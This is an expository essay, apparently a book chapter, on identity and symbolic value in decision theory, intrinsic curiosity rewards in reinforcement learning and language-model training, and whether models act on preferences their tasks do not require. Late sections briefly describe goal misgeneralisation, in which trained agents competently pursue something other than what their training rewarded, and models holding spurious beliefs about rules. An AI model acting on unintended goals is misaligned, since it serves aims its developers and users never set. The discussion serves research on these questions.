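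The calculation resembles the one for the chief's monument in the previous section, except that the same person now sends the signal and later interprets it. Suppose the salary is worth 20 to anyone, but a convinced pacifist would hate the work so much that he loses only 5 on balance by refusing. A lukewarm pacifist loses the full 20. If believing himself to be a man of principle is worth 10 to either of them, only the convinced pacifist refuses, so George can later treat his refusal as reliable evidence of his conviction. He needs this evidence only if he doesn't remember his reasons perfectly.

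The model also explains why people may refuse even to think about some trades. If George asks what the laboratory pays, he will have evidence that he would give up his principles for enough money, whether or not he accepts the job. So he may do better not to ask. Bénabou and Tirole show that people who have invested heavily in an identity may keep investing in it after doing so stops benefiting them.

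Mountaineers may be doing something similar. Mountaineering involves long stretches of cold, boredom, headaches and fear, and George Loewenstein thought it a hard case for any theory in which people act for the sake of what they experience. In *Because It Is There* (Loewenstein, 1999), he drew on climbers' own accounts to suggest that they want to prove something to themselves, finish what they have started, master a skill and find meaning in their lives. The title is the reason usually attributed to George Mallory for climbing Everest, where he died in 1924. Moollan, in *What's the Value of Mountaineering?*, calls the line a quip, and it does not show which of these motives Mallory had.

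*Why Some Adventurers Chase Danger to Find Meaning* (University of Mississippi, 2025) reports research which found that climbers get more fulfilment from preparation, teamwork and handling risk skilfully than from danger itself. Knowing they could die seems to strengthen their sense of who they are and their ties to other climbers. These are the climbers' own explanations, and people who have spent a month's wages on a climb and endured fear and cold have some reason to find meaning in it.

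Someone who climbs a mountain to prove to himself that he is brave wants the climb as a means, much as some of the people who paid for early news wanted it as a means to relief. If a pill could convince him that he was brave, he would have no reason to climb, but someone who wanted to stand on the summit would still have to go there.

### Offers that make things worse

In the simple version of George's choice, a high enough salary always wins. Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested whether this is true of values that people treat as sacred, meaning they say they would not trade them for any material benefit. The study surveyed about 600 Israeli settlers, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and more than 700 Palestinian students.

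Each participant considered one of several hypothetical peace deals. In the basic deal, the participant's own side gave up something important, such as land in the West Bank or the refugees' right to return to their former homes. Another version added a material benefit, such as a large sum of money. A third had no material benefit, but the other side also gave up something it held sacred. The researchers measured how much participants supported violence against the deal.

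Among people who treated the issue as sacred, offering a material benefit increased support for violence, while a sacrifice by the other side reduced it. For example, settlers who hated the idea of giving up land for peace became more opposed when the deal included payment. Participants who did not treat the issue as sacred did not react this way.

According to *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran and his colleagues also worked in Indonesia, India, Afghanistan and Iran. They found the same effect for issues that originally had no religious meaning, including Iran's right to nuclear capability. That issue is only a few decades old, so a value can evidently become sacred within a lifetime.

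These samples are better than those in much research on sacred values. In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod contrast their random surveys of people in the conflict with the more common practice of recruiting American college students. They also interviewed leaders. But no one in the experiments turned down real money or took up arms. Saying that something has no price is also a sensible way to begin a negotiation, although this does not easily explain why an offer of money would increase support for violence. The offer may have made participants think worse of the people behind the deal.

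The backfiring offers are compatible with a utility function if the meaning of a concession depends on what people get for it. Suppose the laboratory offers George a bonus that raises the value of the job from 20 to 35. If he now feels that he would be selling his principles, and his identity loss rises from 30 to 50, his total falls from −10 to −15 and the bonus has made the job less attractive. The experiments therefore count against treating identity as a fixed loss that money can offset, but they do not show that the participants chose inconsistently.

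Other psychologists, including William Swann and Ángel Gómez, have studied people whose group has become part of who they are, which they call identity fusion. To measure it, they show people pictures of a small circle for the self at various distances from a large circle for the group, and ask which picture fits best. People who choose the one with the small circle completely inside the large one count as fused. In a series of experiments, fused Spaniards were more willing than others to say that they would fight or die for Spain. In one experiment, students imagined a runaway trolley about to kill five other Spaniards, and most of the fused students said they would jump in front of it.

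In 2011, Harvey Whitehouse and his colleagues surveyed 179 members of revolutionary battalions in Misrata, Libya. Among those who had fought at the front, 45 per cent were more strongly fused with their battalion than with their own family, compared with 28 per cent of those who had provided support. This evidence is more convincing than answers to hypothetical trolley problems, because the fighters had risked their lives. But it does not show that fusion led them to fight. Fighting together may have fused them, and the team had no measurements from before the war.

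### Acts that stand for something else

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that decision theory needed more than an extra source of utility. In *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991), he argued that an act can cause an outcome, be evidence of it, or stand for it. George's refusal will not cause peace and is no evidence that peace is coming, but it may stand for being on the side of peace. George then gives the refusal some of the value that he gives to peace. Nozick calls this value symbolic utility.

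The evidential connection is the least familiar of the three. Some Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save and that a hard-working life was a sign of having been chosen. Work could not change God's decision. But a merchant who found himself working hard had better reason to hope, and Nozick notes that this way of thinking has had large social consequences. He proposed that the decision value of an act *A* is a weighted sum of all three:

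DV(*A*) = *W*c × CEU(*A*) + *W*e × EEU(*A*) + *W*s × SU(*A*).

CEU is expected utility that counts only what the act would cause. EEU is expected utility that uses the probability of each outcome given that the person does the act, whether or not the act causes it. SU is symbolic utility, and the three *W*s are weights.

Suppose a Calvinist merchant can spend an afternoon working or resting. Resting is more pleasant, and is worth 30 to him against 20 for working. Being saved is worth 100, and he thinks 40 per cent of people who work are saved but only 5 per cent of those who rest. Working also stands for serving God, which adds a symbolic utility of 10. He gives the causal figure a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each. (The causal column omits his chance of being saved, because it is the same whatever he does.)

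| | Causal | Evidential | Symbolic | Decision value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 20 | 20 + 40 = 60 | 10 | 26 |
| Rest | 30 | 30 + 5 = 35 | 0 | 25 |

He works, by a narrow margin. Without the symbolic term he would rest, since the totals would be 24 and 25.

According to Nozick, principles make one act stand for many. Someone who has resolved to give up dessert may want tonight's cake more than any benefit a single refusal could bring. But if she sees eating it as giving up the resolution, she has to weigh the cake against the harm of every dessert she would eat afterwards. This use of a principle is instrumental, because it helps her get what she wants in the long run. Nozick thinks following a principle can also express something a person values, such as being rational or treating others with respect.

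Nozick defends acting for symbolic reasons against the objection that only consequences should count, since symbolising peace saves nobody. He asks why causing something should be so much better than symbolising it that symbolising it counts for nothing. He also suggests that evolution gave people their taste for symbols just as it gave them their other tastes, so a taste for symbols is no less solid a basis for choice.

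He accepts that symbols can be dangerous. People have died in duels for honour, and he thinks some drug laws survive because they stand for reducing drug use, whether or not they reduce it. He advises looking for another act that has nearly the same meaning without the terrible results. George could perhaps take the job, work slowly and give part of his salary to a disarmament campaign, but that probably wouldn't mean the same to him.

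### What the theorem requires

Decision theorists usually justify expected utility by a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns an agent that chooses between lotteries, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The agent's preferences have to meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
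- Transitivity: an agent that prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C* also prefers *A* to *C*.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*, there is some probability *p*, between 0 and 1 but equal to neither, at which it is indifferent between *B* for sure and a lottery that gives *A* with probability *p* and otherwise *C*.
- Independence: an agent that prefers *A* to *B* also prefers a chance of *A* to the same chance of *B*, if the rest of the lottery is the same in both cases.

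If the preferences meet these conditions, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

None of the four conditions requires an agent to want money, survival or anything else in particular. Suppose a farmer can afford to hold an expensive rite or to save his harvest, but not both. On a scale where having both has a utility of 1 and having neither has a utility of 0, the rite alone has a utility of 0.7 if he is indifferent between it and a 70 per cent chance of having both, with neither otherwise. The harvest alone has a utility of 0.4 if he is indifferent between it and a 40 per cent chance of having both. He therefore holds the rite and loses the harvest, and his preferences can satisfy all four conditions. They could also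 satisfy the conditions if he wanted to know the mass of a particle more than he wanted to eat.

The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent without it can lose money for nothing. The drinker who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea would pay a penny to swap water for coffee, another to swap coffee for tea, and a third to swap tea for water. She would end up with the water she started with and be three pennies poorer. An agent that wants to keep its resources therefore has a reason to get rid of such cycles, but this is not a reason to stop valuing rites, because the farmer loses his harvest once and gets something he wants more in exchange.

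The theorem also applies only to agents whose preferences meet its conditions. It does not show that any person or machine has such preferences or will come to have them.

The continuity axiom rules out some of what people say about sacred values. Suppose George says he would not accept any chance, however small, of helping to make a weapon, whatever he stood to gain. His first choice is a clean conscience with a salary, his second is a clean conscience without one, and his last is helping the weapons makers. Continuity requires that some gamble between the first and last outcomes, perhaps with odds of a billion to one in his favour, be as good to him as the second. George says no such gamble exists, so the preferences he describes violate continuity.

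Nobody could exploit George as they could the tea drinker, because his preferences contain no cycle. Mathematicians can describe them with two numbers instead of one, using the second only to break ties in the first, as a dictionary uses the second letter to order words that share a first letter. But living this way would be very hard. Almost any job in chemistry carries some tiny chance of helping a weapons maker, so George could hardly work at all. Most people who call a value sacred do accept small risks to it, as a believer does by lighting candles in a wooden church. They usually refuse to trade the value openly for something else, and the theorem allows them to refuse.

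### Does symbolic value break the rules?

Nozick thought that symbolic utility does not obey the expected utility formula. A one-in-ten chance of reaching a goal need not have a tenth of the goal's symbolic value, and may not symbolise the goal at all. He suggested that certainty itself has symbolic value, which might explain some well-known violations of the conditions of expected utility theory.

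In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a clear example. When they offered people a choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, 80 per cent took the certain 3,000. They also offered a choice between a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, and this time 65 per cent preferred the chance of 4,000. The choices were hypothetical. With a utility of zero for winning nothing, someone who chose with the majority both times would need

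*U*(3,000) > 0.8 × *U*(4,000) and 0.25 × *U*(3,000) < 0.2 × *U*(4,000).

Multiplying the first inequality by 0.25 gives the opposite of the second, so no utilities can fit both choices. This violates independence.

Such a person can lose money much as the tea drinker does. Suppose she has a ticket that pays 3,000 if a first draw succeeds, which has a 25 per cent chance. She pays a pound to swap it for one that gives her an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 if the draw succeeds, because she prefers the overall 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. If the draw succeeds, her original ticket would give her 3,000 for certain, so she pays another pound to swap back. She has spent two pounds to end up with the ticket she started with. She could avoid this by making a plan before the draw and sticking to it, and Nozick thinks principles are for this kind of thing.

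Defenders of the theorem can reply that she has described the outcomes too crudely. If she cares about certainty, "3,000 for certain" and "3,000 by luck" are different outcomes, and she may value them differently without breaking any rule. But measuring utility with the theorem requires placing outcomes in lotteries, and nobody can have a 25 per cent chance of winning 3,000 for certain in a single draw. The finer description removes the inconsistency, but some of the necessary comparisons then involve lotteries nobody could face.

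Symbolic value can also depend on the alternatives. In one of Sen's later examples, a polite guest will take an apple from a bowl that holds two, but not from a bowl that holds only one. Adding a second apple reverses her choice between having an apple and having nothing. Her choices become consistent if we again describe the outcome more finely, as "taking the last apple". Nozick was wary of this method. If a person's reasons for an act affect its value, counting that value among the act's results gives the person a new reason, which may change the value again. He therefore kept symbolic utility as a separate term with its own weight.

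Nozick's position may be closer to the standard one than it appears. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey worked out how to measure utilities and beliefs together, using bets on events that the person does not care about in themselves, such as a coin toss. *Nozick, Ramsey, and Symbolic Utility* (2008) connects symbolic utility with the events people do care about, which Ramsey had to avoid, and argues that symbolic utility is part of how expected utility is constructed. Nozick also says that we should measure ordinary utilities where acts have no symbolic connections. On both accounts, expected utility is derived from situations in which symbols are absent or controlled for.

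Most of the motives in this section do not need this repair. George's refusal, the farmer's rite and a mountaineer's wish to reach the summit can all fit the theorem as ordinary preferences about what happens and what the person does. But when people value certainty itself, or when an act's meaning depends on the other options available, symbolic value breaks the theorem's conditions if we describe outcomes only by what the person receives.

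### When a theory fits everything

If we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, we can explain away any inconsistency. The tea drinker could say that coffee when she might have had tea is a different drink from coffee when she might have had water, and her cycle would disappear. The philosopher John Broome concluded that we should count two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. It seems reasonable to care about taking the last apple, but not about which drink one has turned down. So although the theorem doesn't restrict what an agent may value, we can't use it to call anyone inconsistent without judging which differences are worth caring about.

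An economist who infers George's identity loss from his refusal has the same problem as one who infers Rodia's utilities from how he spent his evenings. If George then refuses a salary worth 40, the economist can raise the loss from 30 to 45 to explain the refusal. Nozick's weights are just as easy to adjust. He admits that the weighted formula gives little guidance by itself, and says he would welcome a theory that restricted the weights.

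An identity term is informative when we estimate it from some observations and test it against others. If George's identity loss from weapons work is 30, he should refuse a salary worth 25 from any weapons laboratory, accept one worth 35, and have no objection to a paint factory. If he wants to prove his values to himself, as Bénabou and Tirole suppose, refusing should matter less to him when he has little choice, because it would then be poor evidence of those values. If he is worried about what his friends will think, he should be more willing to take the job in secret.

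Akerlof and Kranton apply their model to the jobs that men and women do. In 1970 two-thirds of either male or female workers in the United States would have had to change occupation for the sexes to be evenly spread across jobs. By 1990 the figure was 53 per cent, and they attribute much of the fall to changing ideas about what men and women should do. This is plausible, but the law and women's education also changed in that period, and it is hard to tell whether people feel less conflict between their identity and a job unusual for their sex, except by seeing more of them take such jobs. The fusion researchers avoid this problem by measuring identity with their circles before they ask what people would do for the group.

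Nozick's account of drug laws also suggests a test for symbolic motives. He takes it as a sign of such a motive when people keep supporting a policy despite strong evidence that it does not work. But people might also do this because they stubbornly disbelieve the evidence. Nozick also expects people with a symbolic motive to give up the policy more readily if a reformer offers another that expresses the same concern. People who disbelieve the evidence would have no reason to accept the replacement, and people who care only about results would drop a failed policy without one.

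## Why would an artificial agent be given motives beyond its task?

An engineer who trains an artificial agent writes down exactly what earns it a reward, whereas an economist has to guess how much George's principles matter to him from the jobs he refuses. Rewarding the agent only for success at its task often works badly, even when success is all the engineer cares about.

Engineers train many artificial agents by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number set by a rule the engineers have chosen. In a game, the rule might give 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. The agent begins by acting more or less at random, then gradually adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in total, usually counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. The reward only steers learning, and the method works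 the same way whether or not the agent feels anything.

### A reward that differs from the goal

In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treated the choice of reward as a problem in its own right. A designer has an agent that learns in some fixed way, and a measure *F* of how well the agent's life went. The designer tries out many reward rules *r*, lets the agent live under each of them in a range of environments, and keeps the rule with the highest average *F*:

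best reward = argmaxᵣ E[*F*(*h*)],

where *h* is the history of everything that happens to an agent that learns from *r*. The agent pursues *r*, and only the designer uses *F*. Rewarding *F* directly is one of the options, so the best rule can never do worse than that by the designer's measure, but it can do much better.

In one simulated world, a bird lives in three short corridors that join at one end. A worm waits at the far end of one corridor, and the bird can't see it until they are on the same square. Once the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the far end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible in 10,000 steps.

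The bird counts how often each outcome has followed each action in each situation, and uses the counts to plan. A situation includes only what the bird can observe at that moment: where it is, whether it is hungry and whether there is a worm beneath it. The bird keeps no record of which corridors it has just searched.

Suppose the bird earns a reward of 1 for eating and nothing for anything else. At first every action looks equally worthless, so it wanders at random until it finds a worm, say in the top corridor. The next worm must be in a different corridor, but the bird has only found worms at the end of the top one, so it keeps going back there. After one success and 99 failures, it still estimates a one in a hundred chance of finding a worm there, which is better than the zero it expects elsewhere. The new worm stays put until the bird eats it, so the bird can keep looking in the wrong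 place for the rest of its life. Birds with this reward ate 1.1 worms on average, while birds that moved at random ate 60.5.

Singh and colleagues then added a reward for doing something the bird had not done lately. If the bird last took the same action in the same situation *c* steps ago, it earns 1 − 1/*c*, multiplied by a weight. Before weighting, repeating an action immediately earns nothing, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9. With the best weights they found, 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for novelty, the birds ate 408.7 worms. These birds were just as wrong about where the worms were, but the novelty reward made them leave the corridor they had just searched and try the others. They still needed some reward for eating, because without it they would have had little reason to eat a worm they were standing on.

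A designer who only wants a bird to get worms does best by building one that mostly pursues variety. Singh and colleagues think of natural selection as another such designer, and they mention hungry rats that would rather explore than eat.

An extra reward can be too strong. In one experiment, an agent could open boxes that held no food until halfway through its life. The best of the 54,000 reward rules tested made opening a box more rewarding than staying hungry beside a closed one, so the agent already knew how to reach and open the boxes when the food arrived. Under some other rules, agents kept the boxes open even more of the time but neglected to eat.

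### When the agent has fewer limits

The bird needs the novelty reward because its memory is poor. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, conjectured that an agent with no such limits would do just as well if its reward were the designer's goal. To test this, they let the bird see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. A bird that could not plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. A bird that could plan eight steps ahead could always foresee its next meal, and no other reward improved on the designer's goal. At planning depths between these, the novelty reward helped, sometimes by at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

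They also hid the worm again and compared the novelty-seeking bird with an agent that kept track of where it had already looked. The bird ate about 0.075 worms per step, and the agent with the better memory ate about 0.115, roughly 50% more. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who make a similar argument about evolution. They argue that a creature that fully understood how the world worked would leave more descendants if it cared only about having descendants than if it also cared about food and sex for their own sake.

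The evidence for the conjecture comes from a world of nine squares, and Sorg and colleagues did not prove that it holds in general. They also chose the best reward afresh for each kind of agent. An agent that becomes more capable doesn't automatically lose a reward that its designer gave it when it was less so. (Whether a very capable agent would still have any use for curiosity comes up later.)

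An agent's limits also determine which extra reward it needs. In another of their worlds, the shortest way to the food led through a dark room where the bird could not tell two squares apart. When rewarded only for eating, the bird went in and out on the same side because it expected to come out on the other side sometimes. The best reward included a heavy penalty for places where the bird's predictions kept failing. With that reward, the bird walked round the room and ate 0.090 worms per step instead of 0.014.

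### Rewarding surprise

Most research on artificial curiosity has rewarded agents for surprise. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed giving an agent a model that predicts the agent's next observation, and rewarding the agent whenever the prediction is wrong. As the model learns, familiar places become predictable and stop producing reward, so the agent has to go somewhere new to get more.

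An agent that tries to predict every detail of an image runs into trouble, because it will never learn to foresee how each leaf on a tree moves in the wind. In 2017 Deepak Pathak and his colleagues had the agent predict a summary of the next image instead. Its reward was

*r*ₜ = (*η*/2) × ‖*φ̂*(*s*ₜ₊₁) − *φ*(*s*ₜ₊₁)‖².

Here *s*ₜ₊₁ is the next image, *φ* summarises it as a list of numbers, *φ̂* is the agent's prediction of that list, and *η* scales the reward. If the true summary is (2, 5), the prediction is (2, 3) and *η* is 0.1, the squared distance is 4 and the reward is 0.2. The team trained *φ* by having a network infer each action from the summaries before and after it. This encourages summaries that include whatever the agent's actions affect and omit the leaves.

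A year later Yuri Burda, Pathak and others tried curiosity as the only reward in 54 environments, most of them Atari games. The agents never received the game's score, but they did better than random play in at least 70 per cent of the Atari games and discovered 11 levels in Super Mario Bros. Games suit this method unusually well, because their makers put new scenery where a good player will go and send a player who dies back to the start. The agents got no reward for staying alive, but they learned to avoid dying because the start of the game no longer surprised them, so their survival was instrumental. In a second paper that year, Burda and other colleagues combined a related bonus with the score and beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge, where points are so hard to reach that agents rewarded only for the score had usually learned very little.

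Burda's team also showed how curiosity can distract an agent. They put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel, which brought up a random picture. The agent could never predict the next picture, so changing the channel always gave it a curiosity reward. With the television there, agents learned to find the end of the maze much more slowly, though some eventually succeeded. Pathak's summary does not solve this "noisy TV" problem, because the agent's own action changes the picture.

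One remedy, which Schmidhuber also proposed, is to reward a fall in the error instead of the error itself. Suppose an agent visits a puzzle and a noisy television four times each:

| | Error on each visit | Total reward for error | Total reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Television | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error prefers a television showing random noise to a puzzle it can learn to solve. Rewarding progress in prediction reverses that preference, but progress is hard to measure when the errors are noisy. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldLLM, a system in which a language model proposes and revises hypotheses about its environment. Rewarding progress worked less well in WorldLLM than rewarding error, because progress was hard to estimate.

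### Curiosity bonuses for language models

The earlier experiments used game-playing agents, but much of the recent work of this kind concerns language models. Developers often train these models on problems with checkable answers and reward only correct answers. A model trained this way may settle too early on a few familiar lines of reasoning and stop trying others.

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, therefore paid a bonus for answers that the model itself considered improbable. For an answer of *T* tokens (words or parts of words) to a question *q*, the bonus is

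*B* = −(1/*T*) × Σₜ log *π*(*o*ₜ given *q* and the earlier tokens),

where *π* is the probability the model gave to the token *o*ₜ. The full reward is

*r* + *ω* × min(|*r*|/*κ*, *αB*),

where *r* is the ordinary reward and *ω*, *κ* and *α* are settings. The minimum caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward, so a wrong answer with a negative reward cannot earn a positive one just by being strange.

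Researchers trained a model with four billion parameters, small by current standards, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The result depended on how they reduced the bonus during training.

| Bonus | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 48.2 |
| Constant throughout | 48.2 |
| Reduced in a straight line | 48.7 |
| Reduced along a curve | 49.7 |
| Strong at first, then cut abruptly | 50.6 |

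These gains are small. One of the tests, the 2024 AIME competition, has only thirty questions, and the bonus added less than one correct answer on average. The bonus made more difference when the model had sixteen attempts at each question, which is where a wider search should help most. It raised the share of questions solved at least once from 41.9 to 48.5 per cent, or about two more questions. The bonus helped only if the team later removed it, perhaps because the answer to a mathematics problem stays the same, whereas the bird had to keep exploring all its life because the worms kept moving.

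Other attempts have had mixed results. Dai and colleagues first tried to reward rare lines of reasoning by counting how often each kind occurred, but their method put most answers into the same few categories. *Count Counts* (2025) reports significant gains from a different way of estimating the counts, so the idea may be sound. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) describes an agent that earned a bonus for retrieving a set of documents that no other attempt in the same batch had retrieved. It improved less than an agent trained on the task reward alone, but a hardware problem stopped its training at epoch 8 of 10, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

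The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that simply adding a novelty bonus to the task reward can distort learning. The method in *ExTra* (2026) rewards novelty only when the answer is correct, so it doesn't encourage the model to fail in new ways. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) does much the same, after some other ways of encouraging variety performed worse than the baseline in small trials.

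It is debatable whether any of this is curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, argue that the bonus in *CDE* measures how much a model's own words surprise it, whereas curiosity should concern how the world responds to the agent's actions. The survey also classes as intrinsic motivation a method called INTUITOR, which rewards a model only for being certain of its answers, nearly the reverse of Dai and colleagues' bonus. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) stays closer to the older idea. Its agents predict what they will see and look for observations that could prove those predictions wrong.

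### Taboos in simulated groups

Engineers have had less reason to build agents that perform rituals. The closest counterpart comes from research on silly rules. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule silly if nobody else gains directly when a person follows it. It gives the example of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil, whose men spend four hours or more a day making and repairing arrows. On nine foraging trips the men carried 402 arrows and used nine. They mock the one man who makes his arrows unusually long and decorates them with bright feathers.

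Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members who rely on bystanders to punish anyone who breaks a rule. When an important rule is at stake, the potential victim gains 1 if the bystander is someone who punishes rule-breakers and loses 1 otherwise. If 60 per cent of members punish, the victim gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, so the group is worth staying in. If only 40 per cent do, the victim loses 0.2 on average. Members don't know what percentage of the group punishes, and they can leave at any time.

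Silly rules let members of a group find out who punishes rule-breakers while nothing important is at stake. In one test, most members were punishers but everyone had become unsure of this. When nine out of ten interactions concerned silly rules, about three-quarters of the groups survived roughly 250 important interactions per member, with about 50 members left on average. The surviving groups with fewer silly rules had lost most of their members. When too few members were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. These benefits depended on the rules being easy to uphold. When the rules were hard to uphold and members already knew whom they could rely on, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly.

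The members of these groups had fixed characters, but pointless rules can also help agents that have to learn how to punish, as Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Their earlier paper, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), gives the details. Eight agents gather berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every further berry is worth only 1 point to that agent. The agents can also fire a beam that takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. If a berry is taboo, the others see any agent that eats it change colour, and hitting an agent marked in this way brings a net gain of 15 points.

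Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous berry, because the harm came so long after they ate it. With a taboo on that berry, they learned first to punish offenders and then to avoid the berry. Köster and colleagues then added a second taboo, on a harmless berry. Agents with both taboos avoided poison better, and their populations did not relapse into shooting agents that had broken no taboo, which happened in some populations with only one. The researchers think the extra taboo helped by giving the agents more practice at punishing.

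Even a justified punishment left the group 20 points worse off overall. In the 2020 experiment, the silly rule raised the group's total reward only in the middle of training, though Köster and colleagues later reported an improvement in overall returns. The benefit tended to be larger when the poison was harder to identify, although the pattern was uneven. This broadly fits Sorg and colleagues' conjecture, because the rule helped most where the agents had the most trouble learning on their own.

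The researchers gave these agents their taboos, along with 15 points for enforcing them and a loss of 35 for being caught breaking them. A person may keep a fast in private, but nothing in the experiment suggests that an agent would avoid the harmless berry if the others had no beams to punish it with. Language models sometimes believe in rules that do not exist. In *NormGym* (2026), 43 per cent of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs were spurious. But wrongly believing that a group requires something is different from valuing a rule for its own sake.

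### From a training reward to a motive

Whether a reward becomes a motive depends partly on how the agent works. The bird in the corridors uses its reward rule every time it plans, so novelty is one of its final goals as long as the rule rewards it. A language model in ordinary use usually receives no reward. Training has changed the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and those changes may or may not have given it a motive that resembles the training reward.

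Some other agents learn to estimate how much reward a plan will bring, then use the estimate to choose between plans. *Reward Function Design* points out that this estimate tends to match the true reward during training but will differ from it in unfamiliar situations. One result is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues something other than what its training rewarded. In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and their colleagues trained agents to reach a coin that was always at the far right of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the far right. Similarly, an agent rewarded for novelty might end up seeking doors if doors usually led to new rooms during training.

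An agent that explored a lot during training may have learned to explore out of habit, as a useful method or as an end in itself. These would look the same in the training environment, but researchers could tell them apart by changing that environment in two ways.

| What the agent learned | Its usual way of exploring stops revealing anything new | It learns that new information can't help with its task |
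|---|---|---|
| A habit | Carries on as before | Carries on as before |
| Exploration as a means | Looks for another way | Stops |
| Novelty as an end | Looks for another way | Keeps seeking novelty |

The second change resembles the experiments in which people and monkeys gave up some of their reward to learn the outcome of a gamble early. Getting the information should require giving up some reward, so that an agent that doesn't value it for its own sake has a reason to refuse. The experimenter should also check that the agent has learned that the information is useless, since otherwise it may be making the same mistake as a treasure hunter who overestimates the odds. Comparing the agent with one trained the same way but without the bonus would show whether the bonus caused the difference in their behavior.

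Amayuelas and colleagues suggest a related test for curiosity. A curious agent should prefer the more informative of two actions that are about equally good for its task, and the preference should disappear when the experimenter turns off the agent's internal reward for learning. That would show that the reward was driving the behaviour at the time. Showing that a training reward had become a lasting motive would require the preference to persist after the reward was removed. The evidence would be stronger if the preference also survived further training that rewarded only the task, because such training tends to remove any behaviour that lowers the score.

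The nearest evidence so far concerns skill. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports on language-model agents rewarded for discovering things about their environment. When given time to explore before a task, they consistently did better at it, while most agents trained only on tasks gained little from that time or did worse. But the experimenters provided the time to explore, and the information was useful, so an agent that explored only to do the task better would have done the same.

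Dai and colleagues tested their models on mathematics after reducing or removing the bonus, which shows whether it helped the models find correct answers. A test of whether it also left them preferring unusual answers would need to offer the finished models a choice between a familiar answer and an unusual one that scores slightly lower, then compare their choices with those of models trained without the bonus.

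## Do today's language models act on preferences their tasks do not call for?

A bonus for unusual answers is one way a language model might acquire a motive that its users never asked for. But researchers have also found consistent preferences in ordinary commercial models, including some that their developers had no obvious reason to want. Given the choice, many models write about memory or silence, and most avoid dull work. (A preference here is just a stable tendency to choose one thing over another, whether or not the model feels anything.)

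Many of these experiments ask a model what it would like to do, and a model that picks a favourite subject when told to is only doing its task. The evidence for a motive is stronger if the preference affects unrelated work, or if the model acts on the preference even when that means giving up something it needs.

### Free time

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six leading models three times each without giving them a task. Each run lasted ten cycles. The model's only tools let it save notes for later cycles and message a human operator.

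In seven of the 18 runs, the model gave itself a project. In one, OpenAI's o3 invented a route-finding method based on ants that leave warning scents as well as attractive ones. It wrote a program to test the method and, since it could not run it, found four bugs by reasoning through the code. In four runs the model experimented on itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, predicted its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong. In the remaining seven runs the model philosophised about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, and Claude Opus 4.1 always philosophised.

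The instructions probably shaped these results. They described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and said that it had to choose what to explore. The runs therefore don't show that a model without a task will explore, though they may show which subjects it favours when it does. Szeider also set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, close to zero. Three runs of a nearly deterministic process should resemble each other, so the consistency of GPT-5 and Opus is less impressive than it looks. (Grok 4, with its temperature at zero, nevertheless did something different each time.)

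A larger study by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), *AI Revealed Preferences*, used more neutral prompts. The team first asked 20 models to write 20 essays each on anything they wanted. A language model classified 84 per cent of the 400 essays as "contemplative", and the most common themes were memory and attention. In a separate test, the team told the models that they had some free time and gave them a terminal, web access and a way to end the session early. The models differed much more in this test. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns such as the Mandelbrot set, while GPT-5.4 read news about astronomy. More capable models did more in each session and covered more topics.

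Reading astronomy news it had no use for is only weak evidence that a model was curious, because the model gave up nothing to read it. The same is true of a treasure hunter who gives up nothing for information. The model was also responding to a prompt, as training had taught it to do, even though the prompt invited it to do anything.

### Choosing between tasks

Wang's team also had the 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. People often say they prefer one thing and then choose another, and models may do the same.

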